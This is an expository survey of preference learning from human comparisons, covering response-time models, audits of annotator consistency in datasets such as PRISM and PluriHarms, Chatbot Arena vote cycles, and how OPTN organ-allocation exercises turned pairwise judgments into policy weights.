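Response times could indicate how strongly a person prefers one option, which a single choice does not. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for each option and answers when the balance reaches a fixed threshold. A larger difference in reward moves the balance faster, so the person answers sooner. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a version with the following predictions, where time is in arbitrary units and excludes the time spent reading the question.

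| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 0.17 |

Choices are nearly the same in the last two rows, but the decision takes half as long in the last. If we count a choice of the first option as 1 and of the second as -1, the difference in reward equals the average choice divided by the average time. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, the variance of an estimate grows exponentially with the size of the weights if it uses choices alone, but only linearly if it also uses response times. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds a general estimation method on the same ratio, and points out that many experimenters have recorded the necessary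 times without planning to use them.

Response times can also help a reward model adapt to a new person. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a model that adapts without retraining, using only examples of the person's choices, cannot do so correctly for every possible person. Adding response times to the examples removes this limitation.

These results assume that the drift-diffusion model is right, and response times have been less useful with real annotators. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that a given annotator answers faster when their preference is stronger. It ranks each annotator's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to match the ranking as well as the choices. With simulated response times, it performed as well as the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data.

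Kaufmann and colleagues then found that response times were not a useful sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared responses from language models. The annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times include much more than the decision. Response times might still work with a simpler annotation form, although long texts would remain a problem because reading time varies.

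Asking people how strong their preferences were did not help much either. MultiPref's annotators had marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Kaufmann and colleagues discarded ties, though they note that a tie could be evidence of a small difference.

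The most useful signal was agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 points, and the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. But the signal is expensive to collect because several people have to judge every pair. Agreement also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. If four rangers all slightly preferred the detour, a designer who treated their agreement as strong preference would give wildlife too much weight.

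## Audits of collected preference data

Most preference data comes from people whose true reward nobody knows, so an analyst can't score the answers against it. The analyst can only check the answers against one another or against answers to a few extra questions. Five such checks are common.

| Check | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | A close call, a change of mind, carelessness or no preference at all | Whether the person answered the intended question |
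| Reworded items | A reaction to the words, or versions that weren't equivalent | Whether both versions mislead people in the same way |
| Swapped order | A habit of picking the first or left-hand option | Other habits, such as favouring long answers |
| Agreement between annotators | Different values, different readings of the question, or noise | Whether everyone shares the same bias |
| Held-out accuracy | Noise, missing attributes or a wrong choice model | Whether the weights describe values or predictable habits |

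Suppose a developer asks which response is more helpful, meaning which one best solves the user's problem, but an annotator always picks the more informative one. The annotator will give the same answers next week, with the responses in either order and the question slightly reworded. A model will predict those answers easily, and colleagues who read "helpful" the same way will agree with them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Position* to argue that consistency checks cannot detect such a misreading. The checks are still worth running because many answers fail them.

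### Repeating the question

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant took part in up to ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their attributes shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. A participant's stability on a pair was the share of times they made their more common choice.

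The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people and showed each of the six pairs twice per session. Stability was at least 99.0% on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% on the three that divided the participants. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people and simpler patients, stability on the harder pairs was between 90% and 95%.

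These percentages overstate how consistent the participants were. Someone who chose 20 answers by tossing a coin would average about 59% stability, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. Stability also differs from the chance that two answers match. Given how much the participants varied, two answers from the same person to the same divisive pair would match about 80% of the time.

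Carelessness probably explains little of this instability. A confirmation window followed each choice, and people went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, those answers averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Answers were less stable when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close calls also reveal the most about how someone trades one attribute against another.

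They also tested whether people's weights changed, by training a separate model on each session and comparing the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. The gap between these figures is not a reliable measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while those of the same person were trained on one session each. Models of an artificial respondent that followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89% of pairs, so more than half of the shortfall from 100% comes from fitting models to so few answers. The rest could come from ordinary noise in people's answers, which the artificial respondent didn't have, without any change in their weights.

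In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate noise from real change. They analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions with eight attributes per patient. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted weights were both unstable than for people whose answers and weights were both stable. For the unstable group, the models usually got worse with time since training.

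Many of the stable participants relied more and more on their favourite attribute as the sessions went on. An analyst should trust their early answers if they were getting tired, but their later ones if they were working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

Researchers repeat chatbot comparisons less often, and the repeat judgments are less consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called the answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.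 With so few repeats, that 15-point gap could be chance, but the researchers took it as a reason to drop the slight preferences before fitting their model. Dropping them probably makes the data more reliable, but the weights then come only from the comparisons people found easiest.

*From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model repeated its own judgments of research articles more consistently than human annotators repeated theirs. The paper warns that this consistency doesn't make the model more accurate.

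### Swapping the order

An annotator who always picks the left-hand response will look perfectly consistent if the analyst repeats each pair in its original order, but will contradict every earlier answer if the analyst swaps the sides. The kidney studies shuffled the sides at random, so this habit would have lowered people's stability.

Even without repeated comparisons, an analyst can check the whole dataset for a habit of favoring one side. If responses were randomly assigned to sides, the left-hand response should win about half the time. A clear excess shows that position affects choices, but not which people or questions are responsible.

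There is little evidence on how individual people respond when the order of two responses is swapped. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored pairs of responses again after a long delay and in reverse order, and every new score was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. But they were judging how similar the responses were, so their scores couldn't show a preference for either position. The same study included pairs of identical responses, and 46 of 48 judgments gave them the top score for similarity. Identical pairs would be a stricter test in preference studies, because anyone who rates one of two identical answers much better must be reacting to something other than the text.

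Language models used as judges are easier to test than human raters, and their verdicts often change with the order of the options. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had models compare research ideas in both orders. When judging significance and clarity, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders in only 72% to 76% of cases.

### Similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues audited ratings rather than choices in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

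| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

The 15-point threshold was chosen because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. On a bell curve, about a third of values lie more than one standard deviation from the average, so a threshold chosen this way will flag many pairs in almost any dataset.

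Both counts also include differences in ratings that a careful annotator should make. In PRISM, the search matched prompts, and in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs the person had rated two different responses or, in one case, slightly different prompts. Ratings are meant to distinguish between answers to the same question. In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those seven. According to the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were differences in the direction they expected.

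The three pairs of equivalent prompts give a fairer measure of how often raters disagreed with themselves, and the rate is still high. For these pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

#### The 44 identical items

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the chatbot were the same. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these cases by likely cause.

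| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no real preference) | 25 | An ordinary greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference (formed on the spot) | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (a misread task) | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

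The term "non-attitude" goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were close to random. The greeting is a good modern example, since it's hard to imagine a preference that would produce all three scores.

We can learn much less from the proportions in the table. The 44 cases were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical items received similar scores, so we can't say how common non-attitudes are. They also classified the cases themselves, partly by asking whether they could think of a plausible preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They present this as support for their categories, but it follows almost directly from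 how they sorted the cases. Some of the variation in scores may also come from context, because PRISM's annotators rate responses as part of a conversation.

#### The reactor prompts

One pair of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms concerned overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The first asked how to override the boron controls and ignore the alarms, and the second asked how to raise the power by changing boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. One annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0.

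That annotator was an extreme case, but the average for the whole group also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7. The other two equivalent pairs show a different pattern. On a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points, yet the averages were only 1.1 points apart. The individual swings cancelled out, so an average over many people would be safe to use. On the reactor pair they did not cancel, and more annotators would only have given a more precise estimate of an average that depends on the wording. (Someone might also argue that the second prompt really is milder, since maximizing power sounds less like sabotage.)

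#### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the result when a developer combines many people's ratings. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They measured each annotator's inconsistency by dividing the variance of that person's scores within a theme by the variance in random sets of the same person's scores. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

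The result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but the ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency because it uses no repeated or reworded items. A theme contains both mild and serious requests, so someone who carefully distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than someone who scores everything near 100. This alone could make the "consistent" annotators look stricter. In simulated panels of five, drawing only on the consistent half flipped 17 prompts and drawing only on the inconsistent half flipped 11. Some prompts near the 50-point line would flip for any random half of the annotators, and without a count of these it is hard to say how much the filter contributes.

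#### Rival explanations

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss an objection that better statistical models could absorb the noise, for example by giving each annotator a separate error rate. They reply that different causes of noise need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude but reword a confusing question, and a single noise model would treat both alike. This is a good reason to investigate causes, although their own classification shows that causes are hard to identify from ratings.

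People who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and inconsistency varied with content and wording, which suggests that the annotators were not simply inattentive. The kidney studies support this more directly, because people there took longer over their unstable answers.

A third objection is that errors average out in large datasets and that current training works well enough. The reactor pair is a counterexample to the first claim. The second remains open because nobody retrained a reward model on the filtered data, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would improve one.

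It is also unclear how far the findings apply to pairwise comparisons. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day will be inconsistent on a 100-point scale but may still choose the same response from each pair. The 68% repeat rate for chatbot comparisons suggests that pairwise choices are inconsistent too, but it comes from only ten people.

Repeating items adds little to a project's cost. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. This is enough to spot someone answering at random, but the measured rate at which an individual repeats their answers would still have a standard error of about ten percentage points.

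### Agreement between annotators

Checking agreement between people doesn't require a second session, but several people must judge the same pair. Many public datasets lack such overlapping judgments, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found when looking for suitable data. The dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is an exception, with 2,582 prompts each judged by at least ten people.

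The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two people give the same answer. This can be misleading when one answer is very common, so researchers often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa adjusts the raw agreement rate for chance. It is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), language-model judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether a legal answer was faithful to its sources. But they labelled 86% of answers fully supported, so judges who picked labels at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4.

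Recently reported agreement between human annotators varies widely with the material. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs of chatbot responses, above an older range of 60% to 75%. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared responses to people with dementia and had a kappa of 0.52 over 400 pairs, and 0.78 on an easier subset. Annotators in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) followed a detailed protocol meant to limit the role of personal taste. Their kappa was 0.71, and all three gave the same label to 70 of 100 items. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found much lower values of 0.27 and 0.39 in two datasets, using a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight. These figures are not evidence that annotators have improved since 2024, because the tasks and measures differ.

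The treatment of ties can greatly change how much annotators appear to agree. When people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time and picked opposite sides 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one called a tie and the other picked a side. Without a tie option, some of these annotators would have to choose, and the resulting agreement could be high or low depending on how they guess.

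Low agreement alone doesn't show why raters disagree. If two rangers disagree about whether to take the detour, they may value wildlife differently, or one may think "better" refers only to punctuality. The designer has to decide how to combine their values in the first case, but should fix the question in the second. Repeating the question helps to separate both cases from noise, since rangers who each stick to their answers are not guessing, but it doesn't show whether they differ in their values or in how they read the question.

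### How accurate can a prediction be?

A model that predicts held-out choices has found a pattern in them. Its accuracy should be judged against how consistently people answer, because no model can predict random choices. If people give the same answer to a repeated question 68% of the time, the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%, assuming their tendencies don't change between sessions.

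The two ends of this range correspond to different kinds of inconsistency. If people give their usual answer 80% of the time on every question, two answers to the same question match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and a model that always predicts the usual answer is right 80% of the time. If people are instead certain about 36% of the questions and toss a coin for the rest, two answers still match in 36% + 32% = 68% of cases, but no model can be right more than 68% of the time.

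For the clear preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the same calculation gives a limit between 74% and 85%. The paper's model, a weighted sum of 12 features, reached 72.8% on people it had not been trained on, so it may already be close to the limit. A developer who saw only the 72.8% might waste effort on a larger model when the problem is in the answers. Existing methods did much worse. For example, a language model acting as judge reached 59.6%.

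High accuracy can hide unreliable answers. Boerstler and colleagues' models predicted 89% of each person's choices on average, although people often changed their minds about the divisive pairs of patients. Most of the randomly generated pairs were presumably easy, so they dominate the average.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous language models. The test checks whether the log odds around every loop sum to zero. Xing started with 57,477 votes, removed ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

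The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores to see how much of that share could come from sampling error. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and few were as large as the observed one (p = 0.008). No single set of scores therefore fits these votes exactly. The evidence is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

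The misfit is small in practice. Using scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. For two evenly matched models, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate. Someone who wants to know which models are generally better can ignore an error of this size. It matters more for models next to each other in the ranking, where the true difference may be less than two points. The average can also hide larger errors on a few pairs.

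Scores can also be invalid when the cyclic part is small, since a fixed bonus for long or confident answers would pass the test. Each of Xing's items is also a whole language model rather than a single response. Combining many prompts and voters can create cycles that no individual has, and it can also hide cycles that appear only on certain questions. The excess was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but with so few votes this could be chance (p = 0.088).

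### Finding out what people meant

None of these checks would catch an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative", so an analyst needs more than the answers, such as the annotators' reasons. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) wrote a justification for each choice, and a language model sorted the justifications by the factors they mentioned. About 90% mentioned something close to the qualities the annotators were told to judge, such as correctness, while only 5.9% mentioned style. The paper takes this as a sign that its instructions worked. It may be partly right, but the instructions also told annotators what a good reason looks like, and someone swayed by style may not notice or admit it.

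Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criteria, and testing whether different groups interpret the same item differently. A developer could also write pairs of responses where the preferred one depends on how the annotator reads a criterion such as "helpful". For example, if a user asks how to stop a tap from leaking tonight, one response could explain in detail how taps work and the other could say only where to turn off the water. An annotator who prefers the first has probably understood "helpful" differently from the developer, and a few dozen such pairs would show how many other annotators do the same.

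## Organ allocation: public exercises that turned comparisons into weights

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, far more than there are donor organs. In 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation rules, decided to rank patients by a weighted sum of their attributes. It then asked patients, doctors and the public to help set the weights by comparing attributes in pairs. Changing a weight by a few points moves patients up or down a list. The OPTN published the results, many participants' comments and some of its committees' later decisions, so we can trace the numbers from the questions to the policy.

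### From categories to a composite score

The older rules put patients into categories, such as distance zones, and rank them within each. OPTN's white paper *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* explains that a patient in a nearer zone can stay ahead of one in a farther zone, no matter how sick the second patient becomes. Continuous distribution, the new approach, rates each patient from 0 to 1 on every attribute, multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight and adds the results. This composite score has the same form as a linear reward function.

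Clinical data can provide many of the ratings, such as how likely someone is to survive a year without a transplant, but it can't determine how much urgency should count compared with being a child. The OPTN used AHP to set those weights. *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, from the OPTN's contractor UNOS, says that staff explored other methods but chose AHP because patients' and donors' families could use it, not just clinicians.

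### Lungs

The first exercise ran from August to October 2020. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or people connected to them, such as recipients' relatives. They compared six attributes on the 1 to 9 scale, which took eight minutes on average. For a baseline, the OPTN also estimated the weights that would most closely reproduce the rankings under the old rules.

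| Attribute | Old rules | Community | Lung committee, August | Lung committee, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 18% | 28% | 29% |
| Survival after the transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 13% |
| Age (priority for under-18s in the exercises) | 4% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Biology that makes matching difficult | 5% | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| Having donated an organ while alive | – | 11% | 9% | about 3% |
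| Placement efficiency, mainly distance | 81% | 10% | 9% | 6% |

(For the committee's first weight on biology, Alcorn gives 10%, but only the white paper's 19% makes the column add up. The last figure for living donors is what remains after the other five.)

According to UNOS, the 81% weight on distance shocked many people. Alcorn explains that it came from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which is probably too far for a lung to travel. If points fall steadily with distance, the whole range of medical urgency was worth about 380 miles under the old rules. Limiting the range of distances to 1,000 miles would leave that trade-off unchanged but cut the weight on distance to about 49%. Distance did count for a lot, but the 81% mostly reflects the range of distances chosen.

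The new weights have a similar problem. The committee decided that patients under 18 would get all the points for that attribute and everyone else would get none. With the community's weights, a child with the lowest possible urgency would outrank an adult with the highest if they were equal on everything else. Some participants might endorse that, but the exercise didn't include a question about it.

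The lung committee repeated the exercise after the community had finished. Its weight on survival after the transplant moved towards the community's, but its weights on urgency, children, living donors and distance moved away. Overall, its second set of weights was further from the community's than its first.

Groups of participants also disagreed. Staff of organ recovery organizations ranked living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Only transplant hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first. Participants sometimes disagreed about what the question meant. One objected to choosing between urgency and survival after the transplant at all, arguing that the difference a transplant makes to survival is what matters. Another would have answered differently if the question had been about survival beyond the first year.

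### Kidneys

The kidney exercise in early 2022 presented the attributes as descriptions of patients. Participants chose, for example, between "a very nearby candidate" and one who had been waiting 10 to 15 years, and rated the strength of their preference from 1 to 9. Of the 431 participants, 65% were transplant hospital professionals and 10% were patients (Larkin, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). The weights varied between groups. Medical urgency had the highest average rank across the groups and placement efficiency the lowest.

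Describing patients gives people some idea of the amounts involved, but each profile gave only one end of a range. A "very nearby" patient has a large advantage over someone across the country but hardly any over someone in the next town. Four days after the exercise opened, the OPTN changed the description to clarify that the other patient was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. People who had already answered may have imagined a much smaller difference.

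Larkin's text doesn't mention a consistency ratio. One could have been calculated for each participant, because eight attributes require 28 comparisons and only seven are needed to determine the weights. Larkin checks for agreement about which attribute matters more, similar strengths of preference, and outliers. Alcorn describes the same checks for lungs. These three checks compare participants with one another, so they can't detect a participant whose own answers are contradictory.

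In Larkin's account, the group results of all 28 comparisons fit a single order, so they contain no cycle. Medical urgency ranks first, followed by patients who are difficult to match. Children and living donors tie for third place, followed by longevity after the transplant, long waits, patients who need a kidney after a liver transplant, and nearby patients. This consistency suggests that the questions meant something similar to most people, but individuals may still have answered in cycles.

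### How the weights fared in policy

The exercises never bound the committees. *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) states that the heart committee is responsible for the weights and treats the public's answers as one input. The heart exercise drew 702 responses, and all five groups of participants ranked the seven attributes in the same order. Medical urgency received 37% of the weight, being a child 24% and being a living donor 14%. Good prospects after the transplant received only about 6%, and nearness about 3%. Committee members had expected both figures to be higher, and suggested that nearness might need more weight to make allocation efficient.

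Valapour and colleagues report that biology made up 15% of the lung score and patient access, which covers children and living donors, made up 20%. The committee's own answers in October 2020 had given children and living donors about 35%. The committee wanted further analysis before it set the weights for urgency, survival after the transplant and placement efficiency. The white paper describes a method for setting such weights. A committee first names the outcomes it wants, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list without making placement less efficient. An optimization program then searches for weights that produce those outcomes, and a simulation checks for side effects.

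The lung score took effect in March 2023. In the first year, lungs travelled farther and there were more out-of-sequence allocations, in which patients higher on the list are passed over. The OPTN's board changed the weights by emergency action on November 20, 2025. OPTN (2026) describes this as a response to a directive from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN. The change was in effect by May 2026, and HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) says it was meant to make placement more efficient and shorten travel. Two members of the public, commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026), say that it moved five points from biology to efficiency. If so, patients who are difficult to match lost a third of the points available for that disadvantage.

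In a joint letter objecting to the policy, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups write that the board appears to have overridden the unanimous recommendations of its lung committee, and that out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself. The groups have a stake in the outcome, but if the lung committee was unanimous, its view is hard to dismiss. HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026) invited public comments on the policy until July 3.

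The OPTN has not adopted continuous distribution for hearts or kidneys. HRSA's *A Year in Review* says that the agency told the OPTN to pause this work until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. OPTN (2025) records that the pause for hearts would last "until further notice" and that several members of the heart committee feared for patients' safety. In October 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues still described the six-tier system as the current policy for adult hearts. The kidney weights from 2022 therefore record what participants said but are not part of a score in use.

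### Kidney exchange and the limits of adding up

Researchers had already taken a similar approach to kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm picks the swaps that allow the most transplants, but several sets of swaps often tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's preferences to break those ties.

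Freedman and colleagues first asked people which attributes should count. In a second survey, they asked people to choose between patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). These attributes make eight profiles and 28 pairs. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the choices. The young, healthy light drinker had the highest score, more than a hundred times that of the older heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

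In simulation, using the scores changed who received a kidney and made patients with low-scoring profiles less likely to get one. The exact scores mattered little as long as the profiles stayed in the same order. This is reassuring for a tie-breaking rule, which never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient. The same reassurance does not extend to a composite score, which trades every attribute against every other and so depends on the exchange rates between them.

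Researchers have since questioned whether people's moral reasons fit a weighted sum. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney. Participants valued the same attributes to different degrees and used rules of thumb to simplify their decisions. Some changed their minds or lacked confidence in their answers, which is consistent with the unstable answers in the repeated kidney surveys.

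The comments that Larkin collected support this. Several participants wanted nearness to count more for lower-quality kidneys, because a long journey damages them more. One would put children first for the best kidneys and living donors first for most of the others. A single weight on nearness or childhood can't represent these views, although a designer could use separate weights for each grade of kidney. Others rejected the premise that everything else was equal. They objected to comparing a child with a patient whose kidney should last a long time, since a child's kidney probably would too.

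### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that questions about patients mix up means, such as favouring urgent patients, with ends, such as reducing deaths. They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems for hearts instead. In one example, the second of two systems would gain 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than the first and prevent 692 deaths on the waiting list each year. But it would also perform 95 fewer transplants a year, with 55 fewer among patients from disadvantaged communities.

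The questions came from the two-phase method described earlier. Ge and colleagues' method needed about as few questions in simulation, but the two-phase method had 30% less error when answers were noisy. The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8.

#### How well the weights predicted answers

Each participant then answered ten random questions that the researchers had not used to fit the weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers on average, or 80.0% without the 12 answers of "too close to call". Accuracy rises to 93.6% if the researchers also count errors as correct when the predicted difference is at most 0.1, but that figure is less impressive because either answer to such a close question is then correct. No one answered the same question twice, so we don't know how much of the remaining error a better model could have removed.

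Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict answers better than the linear weights by reading people's explanations. For the thirteen participants who had written explanations, the linear weights predicted 82.3% of answers. Three language models given the participants' answers and explanations predicted between 64.6% and 73.1%. The best result from a language model was 79.2%, when it also received the linear weights.

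The researchers take this as support for linear weights. The explanations didn't help these models, but the test covered only 130 answers, and the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is just four answers. Even if the person's real rule is not linear, a language model may also fail because it is bad at making predictions from six pairs of figures. Fitting a model in which the attributes interact would test linearity more directly.

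#### What the optimized policy achieved

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to the averages. They trained it on data from the first three months of 2019 and tested it on data from the rest of that year. They compared it with a simple "greedy" policy that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

| Outcome | Mean weight (standard deviation) | Current rules | Greedy policy | Optimized policy |
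|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplanted within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically difficult to match | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
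| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score relative to the hindsight optimum | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The hindsight optimum is the best allocation possible with advance knowledge of which donors and patients would appear. The last row uses the elicited weights to score a policy that was trained to maximize that score, so it shows that the optimization worked but not that the weights are right. Someone with different weights would score all three policies differently.

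However, the comparison with the current rules doesn't depend much on the weights. The optimized policy is better on five of the six outcomes and worse only on distance, so if the simulation is accurate, almost anyone who cares about these outcomes would prefer it. Most of its improvement over the current rules also required no elicitation, since the greedy policy achieves 92% of that improvement without using the participants' weights.

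The weights matter more in choosing between the greedy and the optimized policy. The optimized one loses 0.11 life years per heart and a few transplants within the first year, but raises the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by 5.4 percentage points. New participants could judge that tradeoff directly, on the same screen that Zilberstein and colleagues used for their questions. Their choices would provide a test that doesn't rely on the fitted weights.

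The life years are predictions, because nobody can observe the outcome of a transplant that didn't happen. A policy that prioritises the highest predictions will tend to favour patients whose benefit the model overestimates, so the true gain over the current rules is probably smaller than the table shows.

#### Who answered

The participants came from academic communities. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates and 15 lived in the northeastern US. Another 22 people stopped after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. This does little harm if they were merely busy, but if they stopped because they found the trade-offs impossible or cared about something that wasn't listed, the weights leave out the people the method fit worst.

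Even setting aside the people who didn't finish, 26 is a small sample. The standard errors of the two largest weights are about 0.03 and 0.04, so another sample might well give survival on the waiting list more weight than life years.

### Averaging people's weights

One reason to average weights across people is that, if everyone's utility is linear, the policy that scores highest under the average weights also has the highest average utility. But this requires putting everyone's weights on a common scale, which their choices don't determine.

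Suppose one person cares only about life years, and another cares equally about life years and survival on the waiting list. If each person's weights must sum to 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the average makes life years count three times as much as survival. Zilberstein and colleagues' formal method instead requires the squares of each person's weights to sum to 1. The second person's weights become (0.71, 0.71), and life years count only 2.4 times as much in the average. The second scale gives more influence to people who spread their concern over several outcomes, though neither scale is more correct.

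The OPTN similarly had to decide how much each group should count. Hospital professionals would have dominated a simple average, so the OPTN also published averages in which every group counted equally. For hearts, averaging the five groups' published weights equally reproduces Messick's overall figures. The 12 laboratory professionals therefore had as much influence as the 396 hospital professionals, or 33 times as much per person. Counting the groups equally made little difference for hearts because the groups agreed, but it could matter a great deal for lungs.

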